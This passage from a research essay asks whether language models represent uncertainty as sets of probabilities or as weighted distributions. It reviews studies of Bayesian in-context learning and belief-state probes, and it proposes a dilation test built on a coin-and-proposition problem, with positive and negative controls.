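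Comparing answers from separate conversations adds noise. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as an event and its opposite, and checked whether a bookmaker could exploit the answers. When each question had its own conversation, the bookmaker could exploit more than half of the cases for almost every model and rule. When the questions shared a conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in thirty for Gemma-4-31B. A "before" interval from one conversation and an "after" interval from another may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the report.

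Noise can also look like a systematic pattern of updating. If an estimate of a belief is too high by chance, the next change will tend to look like a fall, because the same error raises the estimate and lowers the measured change. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for this when it tests whether a model's current belief predicts its next change in belief. Shishkin and Ortoleva had a similar problem, because they used each subject's first price both to classify the subject and to measure the change.

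### What training rewards

The way language models learn gives some reason to expect weights rather than the other internal states discussed so far.

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and training penalizes it by the log loss, −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is one bit when p is 0.5.

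Suppose the training text contains many episodes of the coin-and-proposition problem, all using the 0.6 coin, with q varying evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. Each episode ends by revealing the coin. After "match", heads follows 60% of the time. A model that predicts heads with probability 0.6 has an average log loss of 0.97 bits. Predicting the lower bound, 0.27, gives a loss of 1.31 bits, and predicting the upper bound, 0.86, gives 1.26. A maximin agent with the interval [0.27, 0.86] that had to name one number would choose 0.5, which gives a loss of exactly one bit however the coin landed. Training would push that agent from 0.5 toward 0.6. To get 0.6 from the candidates, a model has to weight them, so training rewards keeping the weights that a credal set leaves out.

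The same reasoning applies to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), a model that is powerful enough, fully trained and able to generalize makes the Bayes-optimal prediction, which averages over possible tasks according to their probability given the examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reaches the same result but cautions that the model has learned to produce outputs as if it were using Bayes' rule, without explicitly applying the rule to a written-down prior.

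The argument describes an ideal predictor working on data like its training data, and real models fall short of that. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites evidence that capable transformers, the type of network behind most language models, follow Bayesian predictions closely on the families of problems they trained on but depart from them on others. Later stages of training also reward answers that people or automated graders rate highly, and these may well include cautious intervals.

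The third and most important limit here is that log loss applies to predictions about text, not to beliefs about coins. To predict how an essay by Joyce continues, a model should give a high probability to a range such as "0.2 to 0.8" where the essay would state one. A single distribution over text can therefore accurately represent set-based reasoning. The argument makes it unlikely that a model's own predictions take the form of a set, but it does much less to explain why a model states a range when asked for one.

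### Martingale tests

If training produces something like a weighted mixture, a model's predictions should be as coherent as those of a single distribution. The rule that the old probability must equal the average of the possible new ones becomes the martingale property when applied to a sequence. Suppose the order of the data carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin. After n tosses, the model should give heads the same probability on toss n + 1 as on toss n + k, averaged over its predictions for the tosses in between. Otherwise its average prediction could change as it generates more data, without any new observations. Falck and colleagues call such changes "introspective hallucinations".

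Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, a model saw 50 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and then generated further tosses. Most models stayed within the limits expected of a Bayesian over 25 more tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but the models left those limits more often over 100 more. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also fell more slowly than it should have as the number of observed tosses grew. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

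In a later paper, *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept the violations but dispute how much they matter. Shuffling the tosses a transformer has seen often changes its predictions, which shouldn't happen with a Bayesian. But after 256 binary symbols, predictions from two Qwen2.5 models, mixed with 1% of a uniform guess, had a log loss only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per symbol higher than the exact Bayesian predictions. They were also closer to the Bayesian average than to a rule that adopts the single best-fitting frequency, especially when there was little data. That rule is a counterpart of maximum-likelihood updating, so the result also counts against the idea that these models keep only the best-fitting candidate.

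In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while it could see its earlier answers. Its probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting it with five independently drawn answers removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues stress that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference, so a model that satisfies it may still not be Bayesian.

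Failing the martingale test is not evidence for a credal set either. Under the generalized Bayes rule, every member of the set satisfies the martingale property, so a model whose predictions violate it resembles an incoherent single distribution more than a coherent set. The test is misleading when applied to a stated bound. When the interval for heads dilates, its lower bound falls from 0.6 to 0.27 after either report, so the fall is predictable. Someone applying the test would judge this irrational, although every member of the set was updated correctly.

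### Belief states inside transformers

Behavior does not settle whether a model holds a set of distributions or a weighted mixture of them, so it is natural to examine the model's internal states. Researchers have learned a good deal about these states, but all their findings so far concern single distributions.

The work starts from hidden Markov models, machines that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. Someone who knows the machine but sees only its tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every token. This list of probabilities is a belief state. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state, and for some machines the points an observer can reach form a fractal.

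In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on tokens from such machines. They then looked for belief states in the residual stream, the main channel that carries activations, the network's internal numbers, from layer to layer. A linear probe, which predicts a target from a weighted sum of activations, recovered the fractal from a network trained only on tokens. The fractal vanished when they shuffled which activations were paired with which belief states.

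For a second machine, different belief states often imply the same next-token probabilities, so a network could predict the next token without representing the differences between those states. The network still represented them, since distances between its internal states closely tracked distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and tracked distances between next-token predictions much less closely (0.31). Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network contains a circuit that performs the Bayesian update.

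Later studies examined how transformers compute belief states and how they represent them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention, the operation that moves information between positions in the text, as building the belief state piece by piece. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five machines into one stream of tokens. An exact joint belief needs 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each machine need 10 in total, and the trained networks used about 10. When the machines weren't independent, networks still began with separate beliefs, at some loss of accuracy, and added dimensions later in training.

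This preference matters for dilation, which depends on a link between two things that seem unrelated. If the informant says "match", the coin landed heads if and only if X is true. A network that stored separate beliefs about the coin and X, without the link between them, would lose what the informant had said.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six open language models rather than toy networks. They prompted each language model with 20,000 tokens from a hidden Markov model, without further training, and repeated this for 40 different hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers edited the activations to encode the belief state of a different history, the language model's predictions moved toward those implied by that history. Inserting a random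 belief state had no such effect. The language models therefore appear to use the information recovered by the probes, at least to predict the next token. It is unresolved whether they use the rest of the belief state for predictions further ahead.

### What a probe would have to find

Each belief state in these studies is one probability distribution over hidden states, that is, one point in the triangle. A credal set would be a region of the triangle, and a second-order distribution would be a region with weights on it. The difference between the last two can be very small. Let q be either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal weight, and let the informant say "match":

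| | Heads if q = 0.2 | Heads if q = 0.8 | Weights after "match" | Overall probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal set | 0.27 | 0.86 | none | none |
| Second-order distribution | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.44 and 0.56 | 0.60 |

The second-order distribution contains everything in the credal set plus one independent number, since the two weights sum to 1. Both explanations therefore predict that a probe can recover 0.27 and 0.86 from the activations. The probe might also succeed even if the model uses neither number, because the prompt states the bounds for X, and a regression on a rich enough set of activations may be able to compute many functions of those bounds.

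To support a set, researchers would have to show that the weight is missing, or at least unused. Failing to decode it would be weak evidence. For the second machine in the 2024 experiments, Shai and colleagues could not find the belief states in any single layer and recovered them only by combining all the layers. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly but has no linear representation of the belief states. A probe could likewise miss a weight that is spread across layers or not represented linearly.

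Intervening on the activations would be more informative. Suppose researchers find a direction that seems to encode the weights on q and shift it so that the average of q rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while the bounds stay in place. In a system with a second-order distribution, the price of a heads ticket after "match" should rise from 0.60 to 0.78. In a system with a set, no inference or choice should change. If researchers instead push the bounds apart and hold the average fixed, the precise Bayesian should report a wider range but keep its price, whereas the maximin agent should offer less. Each candidate should also update separately when the report arrives. The state that sets the lower bound after "match" should set the upper bound after "differ", a swap that would not be expected in a system that merely widens an interval. A system with a second-order distribution would show the same swap,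 so this check can rule out hedging without establishing that the system has a set.

No study covered here has carried out such an intervention, and the existing probes were applied where the difference would be hard to detect. Balcells and colleagues distinguish a model's inference about which machine is producing the tokens from its simultaneous inference about which hidden state the machine is in. A set or a second-order distribution would appear in the uncertainty about the machine. But their main probes used activations after at least 15,000 tokens, when the model's predictions have settled and little of that uncertainty should remain. Probes trained on the first 5,000 tokens recovered a coarser picture for the earliest tokens, which could reflect weights spread over several machines, an unweighted range of machines, or poor prediction.

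It is also unclear how far these results extend to ordinary language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches large models for belief states about things such as a text's topic or style, using a method that splits activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. It treats the existence of such states as an open question. A proposition like X, which a prompt describes in a sentence and assigns a range of probabilities, is even less like the machines on which the probes have worked.

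## A test that could tell the explanations apart

Searches up to early December 2026 found no published study that tests a language model for dilation. Existing work mostly tests whether models follow Bayes' theorem. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tracks how models' beliefs develop over several turns of conversation and assumes that the new evidence in each turn should reduce uncertainty. A believer who correctly dilated would violate that assumption. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) found that larger and more capable models update more consistently with the theorem, but it measured single probabilities.

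The test proposed here gives a model the coin-and-proposition problem under several conditions, chosen so that the rival explanations predict different answers.

### The basic trial

The prompt describes a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, an independent proposition X with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and a truthful informant who will say "match" or "differ". The experimenter asks for the lowest and highest probability of heads, adds the report "match", and asks again. The experimenter then repeats the procedure in a fresh session with "differ", because dilation requires the range to widen after either report.

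The dilation score is

score = smallest width after any report − width before the report.

Under the generalized Bayes rule, the interval for heads widens from 0.6 to [0.27, 0.86] after either report, so the score is 0.58. If only one of the reports widened the interval, the score would be 0. Herron and colleagues measured dilation the same way. A positive score doesn't guarantee that the new intervals contain the old one, so the experimenter has to check that separately.

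Random variation can bias the score in either direction. The smaller of two noisy widths is too small on average. If each stated bound varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the score from a single pair of sessions is too low by about 0.04. Averaging 25 replies for each width before taking the minimum reduces this error to less than 0.01. But a width can't be negative, so a model whose answers vary around a single probability may appear to have a small positive width. Comparing scores between conditions is therefore safer than comparing one score with zero.

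*Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports relying on comparisons. It found that the numbers describing how models revise probabilities changed with the elicitation method, while the general form of the relationship stayed similar.

An experimenter could ask both questions in one session or in separate ones. Filbry and colleagues found that models' answers were more coherent when the questions shared a conversation, but a model that has just written "0.6" may repeat it. Imran and colleagues used separate conversations for probabilities before and after the evidence. Running both versions would show whether the results agree. Either way, sessions should be short, since *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that updating gets worse over long interactions.

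The prompt should also present the report in the same way in every condition. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others led models to use a learned heuristic, which often performed better on the final task. Changing the format could therefore change the update rule that the experimenter is trying to identify.

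### Changing one thing at a time

In one condition, the prompt gives X a probability of exactly 0.3. The probability of heads should move to 0.39 after "match" and to 0.78 after "differ", but remain a single number. The informant is as odd as before and the arithmetic is about as hard. A model that widens its interval here is probably reacting to the strangeness or difficulty of the problem.

Other conditions change the range for X. With a fair coin, the interval for heads should widen by exactly the width of the interval for X, so the ranges [0.4, 0.6], [0.2, 0.8] and [0.1, 0.9] should produce scores of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.80. With the 0.6 coin, the scores should be 0.19, 0.58 and 0.79. If a model widens its interval out of caution, there is no reason to expect its scores to follow this pattern.

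A report about another coin further tests the caution explanation. Suppose a second coin, also with a 0.6 probability of heads, is tossed, and the informant says whether "the second coin landed heads" and X have the same truth value. This report is just as peculiar, but under every member of the credal set, the first coin is independent of the report. The probability that the first coin landed heads should therefore stay at 0.6.

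Comparing a fair coin with the 0.6 coin separates generalized Bayes from maximum likelihood, since the two rules agree only for the fair coin.

None of these conditions distinguishes a credal set from a second-order distribution, because a believer with either one can report the same bounds. To distinguish them, the experimenter can tell the model that the probability of X is either 0.2 or 0.8 and vary the prompt's description of how someone chose between the two values. The first version gives no description. In the second, the person rolled a die and chose 0.8 if the number was even. In the third, they chose 0.8 unless the die showed a one. After reporting its bounds, the model states the most it would pay for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads.

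Someone who holds a set of probabilities because the weights are unknown should adopt the weights once the prompt supplies them, so stating equal weights should raise the price that a maximin agent using generalized Bayes would pay. Someone with a second-order distribution who already treats the two values as equally likely would pay the same whether the prompt states equal weights or none. Comparing these two versions of the prompt is therefore the most useful test.

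### The predictions

The table gives the predicted answers after "match". The coin lands heads with probability 0.6 except in the fair-coin column. The last column gives the ticket price without weights, with equal weights, and with weights that favor 0.8.

| Hypothesis | Fair coin | 0.6 coin | X known to be 0.3 | Report about another coin | Ticket prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set, generalized Bayes | [0.20, 0.80] | [0.27, 0.86] | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.27, 0.60, 0.78 |
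| Set, maximum likelihood | [0.20, 0.80] | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.86, 0.60, 0.78 |
| Set, infra-Bayesian, nothing paid after "differ" | [0.20, 0.80] | [0.27, 0.82] | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.27, 0.60, 0.78 |
| Set, keeps the known chance | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.78 |
| Second-order distribution | [0.20, 0.80] | [0.27, 0.86] | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.78 |
| Hedging | [0.35, 0.65] | [0.45, 0.75] | [0.24, 0.54] | [0.45, 0.75] | 0.60, 0.60, 0.78 |
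| Recall of the fair-coin answer | [0.20, 0.80] | [0.20, 0.80] | 0.30 | [0.20, 0.80] | none |

Some rows need extra assumptions. The hedger has precise beliefs and, after hearing a report, widens its answer by 0.15 on each side. The model that relies on recall recalls only that the probability of heads takes on the interval for X, and it doesn't account for the informant talking about another coin. The believer who keeps the known chance does so only while the probability of X is imprecise.

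The price predictions for sets assume maximin. Under Levi's rule, someone with the interval [0.27, 0.86] may either buy or decline the ticket at any price between 0.27 and 0.86. Erratic choices in that range could therefore come from a set, but they could also come from noise.

A price below 0.60 is only weak evidence that a model holds a set of probabilities, because models may price bets with unknown odds lower for other reasons, as with the urns in *Sparks of Rationality*. Stronger evidence would be a price that tracks the lower bound on the probability of heads as the range for X widens. With ranges of [0.4, 0.6], [0.2, 0.8] and [0.1, 0.9] for X, a maximin agent would pay 0.50, 0.27 and 0.14 for the heads ticket.

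Yang and colleagues also wrote a betting prompt, but it would not work for this purpose. The model must give a buying price for each possible answer, maximize expected profit, and make the prices total exactly one dollar. A maximin agent with a wide interval would offer much less than a dollar in total for tickets on heads and tails, so the last requirement would rule out the answers that suggest a set of probabilities.

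### Varying the foregone payoff

To test for infra-Bayesian updating, the prompt has to state what the model would have received if the informant had said the other word. The experimenter can then ask what tickets on heads and on tails are worth after the report, and work out the bounds from those values. For the 0.6 coin, the predictions after "match" are:

| Payment if the informant had said "differ" | Generalized Bayes | Maximum likelihood | Infra-Bayesian |
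|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | [0.27, 0.86] | 0.86 | [0.27, 0.82] |
| 1, however the coin landed | [0.27, 0.86] | 0.86 | [0.43, 0.86] |
| 1 if the coin landed heads | [0.27, 0.86] | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Only the infra-Bayesian answers depend on the payment. In the last row they match the maximum-likelihood answers, so the experimenter should repeat that condition with a fair coin. Maximum likelihood then gives [0.20, 0.80], and the infra-Bayesian value is 0.80.

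The difference between 0.82 and 0.86 in the first row is too small to be strong evidence. The change in the lower bound from 0.27 to 0.43 is easier to detect and is hard to explain as a change of belief about the coin.

### Recall, calculation and role-play

Invented settings make recall less useful. In one such story, a machine stamps gold lids with probability 0.6 and silver lids otherwise, and a seal at another factory holds with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. An inspector says "same" if the lid is gold and the seal holds, or if the lid is silver and the seal leaks, and says "different" otherwise. Some of the stories should have an instrument give the report instead of a person, because Jhang found that models' estimates spread out more when information came as hearsay.

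A more lopsided coin also makes it easier to tell when a model is recalling the published answer. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.8, generalized Bayes gives [0.50, 0.94] after either report, whereas a model that remembers the published answer would still give [0.20, 0.80]. Using new numbers in every story makes memorization harder still. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) applied this principle in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* when they trained small transformers to infer a hidden one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. They trained on 100,000 of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, so the networks could not have memorized the ones in the test.

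A model could still calculate its answers when the stories and numbers are new, so each condition should be run with and without written reasoning. If the generalized Bayes pattern appears only with written reasoning, the model has shown that it can calculate the bounds, but its answers are weak evidence of how it holds beliefs at other times. If the pattern also appears in quick choices that never mention bounds, calculation is a less likely explanation, although the model may still be able to calculate without writing anything down.

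*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models to estimate population statistics with 95% intervals, using low, medium and high reasoning effort. More reasoning did not always improve the intervals, which contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The study then adjusted their widths until they reached that rate. An experimenter can't correct a lower probability of heads this way, because there is no true lower probability to compare it with. The best available standard is the interval that follows from the numbers in the prompt.

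*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) gave models several rules for updating beliefs and found that large models could reproduce the behavior each rule predicts. They were worse at Bayesian updating, and deviated from its predictions even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. An experimenter could add sessions that tell the model to apply generalized Bayes, maximum likelihood or a weighted average. If the model can follow all three on request, its answers without instructions show which one it uses by default.

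The full design has ten conditions, four stories, three widths, and versions with and without written reasoning. At 25 replies per combination, it needs only 6,000 replies. The experimenter should also report results for each story separately, because a pattern that appears in only one story may come from its wording.

### A system that is known to hold a set

Before drawing conclusions about an ordinary language model, researchers should try the test on systems whose structure they know. The positive control should be a system that uses a set. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* describes a suitable design, which adds five small modules, called LoRA adapters, to one fixed language model and trains them on the same dataset. The adapters differ in size, learning rate, the parts of the network they modify, and the random sample of training examples they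 see.

Each adapter produces its own probabilities for the possible answers, and the credal set contains these five distributions and all their weighted averages. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every alternative. If no answer passes, it returns every answer that this comparison doesn't rule out. The system uses the whole range of probabilities to choose and never weights the adapters, so its representation is set-valued by design.

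The researchers built such systems from Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On two multiple-choice datasets, the systems committed to an answer on 73% to 91% of the questions, and about 90% to 98% of those answers were correct. To check the intervals, the researchers grouped questions by the midpoint of the chosen answer's interval and compared each group's accuracy with its average interval. The accuracy fell inside the interval in 24 of 30 groups and below it in the other six. Five adapters can miss plausible alternatives, so the intervals tend to be too narrow.

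The researchers also corrupted the supporting fact for each question in one dataset. The systems then committed on 65–71% of questions, down from 87–92%, and returned about 2 answers on average, up from about 1.2. So these systems become less definite when the evidence is bad, but this isn't dilation, because the comparison is between good and bad evidence.

A set can also be wide for a trivial reason. On a question about what families prepare for a festival, one system's five adapters gave probabilities from 0.029 to 0.938 that the answer would start with the word "special". Much of the disagreement was over whether to write "special" or "Special". After the system grouped the answers by meaning, all five adapters gave the shared meaning a probability between 0.78 and 0.87. A researcher who uses such a system as a control should add up the probabilities of all the ways of writing "heads"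 before measuring the width.

To build the control for the coin-and-proposition problem, researchers could train five adapters on simulated episodes with the 0.6 coin and use a different probability of X for each adapter. If the adapters learn their episodes well, they should give these probabilities of heads:

| Probability of X in training | Before the report | After "match" | After "differ" |
|---|---|---|---|
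| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.27 |

Before the report, the system would commit to heads, because every adapter gives heads a probability of 0.60 and tails 0.40. Whichever word was reported, the interval for heads would then be [0.27, 0.86] and the interval for tails [0.14, 0.73]. These intervals overlap, so the system would return both answers instead of committing to one. If the proposed test didn't detect dilation in this system, a negative result for an ordinary language model would be weak evidence that the model doesn't dilate.

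A simple average of the five adapters would not be a suitable precise counterpart, because it gives heads a probability of 0.60 before the report and 0.58 after either word. Those probabilities can't come from a single distribution. A Bayesian average gives more weight to the adapters that assigned the report a higher probability, and its probability of heads stays at 0.60.

*Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025) offers another possible positive control. Its network assigns probability to sets of possible next tokens without dividing it among the members of each set. These assignments define a belief function, which is a kind of lower probability with its own credal set. But the network learns to predict a belief function for each text instead of applying a stated update rule to an old one, so researchers would know that it represents uncertainty with a set, but not which row of the table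 it should match.

### A system that is known to hold weights

For the negative control, researchers can train a small transformer on simulated episodes and draw the probability of X for each episode from a known distribution. *Learning Source Structure* shows that small networks can learn such a prior very accurately. One two-layer transformer learned from tosses of coins whose probability of heads was 0.2 or 0.8, and another learned from coins with any probability from 0 to 1. On test coins with a probability of 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's total log loss over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, compared with a difference of 2.290 bits for exact Bayesian predictors with the same two priors.

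If the probability of X is spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, a well-trained predictor should keep heads at 0.60 after either report. If the average is 0.7 instead, it should move heads to 0.78 after "match" and 0.39 after "differ". Researchers should check the predictor against the exact probabilities before using it as a control. Agarwal and colleagues compared their networks' uncertainty with the exact Bayesian uncertainty at every position and found differences of only 0.001 to 0.0001 bits. They also compared the full distributions, because different distributions can be equally uncertain, as are a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 and one that lands heads with probability 0.4.

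Agarwal and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks in which a network tracks a hidden state or eliminates hypotheses. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) uses the same method to test whether a transformer's implicit probabilities for competing model classes match the exact ones. That is closer to the present case, where the predictor has to weigh different values for the probability of X.

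A small predictor only outputs probabilities for the next token, so it can't state the lowest and highest probabilities it finds plausible. Researchers can use it to check the single-probability predictions but not the stated intervals. To check the intervals, they could write a simple program for each row of the table of predictions, add random errors to its answers, and see whether their analysis identifies the right row. The most important program is the one with a second-order distribution, because the analysis must not classify it as holding a set even though its stated interval for heads will widen by 0.58.

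### Weighing a result

If a model's interval widens after both words, how much should this change our opinion about whether the model has a set? The calculation below compares three hypotheses: a set with generalized Bayes and maximin, a second-order distribution, and hedging. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and each row assumes the results in the rows above it.

| Result | Set | Second-order distribution | Hedging |
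|---|---|---|---|
| Interval widens after both words | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Widening follows the range for X | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| No widening after a report about another coin | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ticket price is close to the lower bound | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Stating equal weights raises the price to about 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The starting probabilities are 10% for a set, 60% for a second-order distribution and 30% for hedging. The probability for a set is low because of the argument that training rewards weights. A reader can update these probabilities by multiplying each one by the numbers in its column for the results observed so far, then rescaling the three products to sum to 100%.

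| Evidence so far | Set | Second-order distribution | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Widening after both words | 10% | 54% | 36% |
| The two checks on hedging as well | 16% | 83% | 1% |
| Both price results as well | 80% | 20% | Less than 1% |

Widening alone raises the odds of a set against a second-order distribution from 1:6 to about 1:5. The two checks on hedging leave those odds unchanged because both hypotheses predict the results equally well. The prices then raise the odds to about 4:1 in favor of a set.

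The final figure depends heavily on how often a model with a second-order distribution would produce the same prices. If such a model is averse to unknown odds, the values 0.10 and 0.20 in its column may be too low. Raising them to 0.30 and 0.40 lowers the final probability of a set to about 40%. Researchers could estimate these values by running the price conditions on programs that combine a second-order distribution with different attitudes to ambiguity.

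The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the model doesn't have a set of probabilities and is only working out what a set-based maximin agent would do. That hypothesis predicts all five results about as well as the hypothesis that the model does have a set, so the results can't distinguish between them. Only the conditions without written reasoning and the choices that never mention bounds provide evidence on this question.

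### If the interval does not widen

A score near zero would count against generalized Bayes, but set-based believers who keep the known chance or use maximum likelihood would also produce it. So would an infra-Bayesian agent whose heads ticket would also have paid out after the other word. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes a model with imprecise confidences about other confidences. Dilation can still occur at the model's lower levels, but assuming a conjecture, the highest level implies ordinary confidences that effectively don't dilate.

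Careless wording could also prevent widening. If the prompt doesn't say that the coin and X are independent, a respondent may allow for any relationship between them. In Gong and Meng's example of a fair coin and a fight, Dempster's rule then leaves the probability of heads at 0.5.

The experimenter can test for a set of probabilities without any updating by asking the model for buying and issuing prices on X before the informant speaks. If the model keeps a wide gap between these prices but gives heads a single probability after the report, it may hold a set and use an update rule other than generalized Bayesian updating. The experimenter can also check Walley's two-toss case, where a believer who agrees with Pedersen and Wheeler would widen the interval.

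The model may also have misunderstood the report, which is the case if it isn't certain after "match" that heads and X have the same truth value. Another possibility is that it can't condition even a single distribution in this problem. If it can't update the probability of heads from 0.60 to 0.39 when X is known to have a probability of 0.3, its answers for a range of probabilities can't be used to tell whether it holds a set of probabilities.
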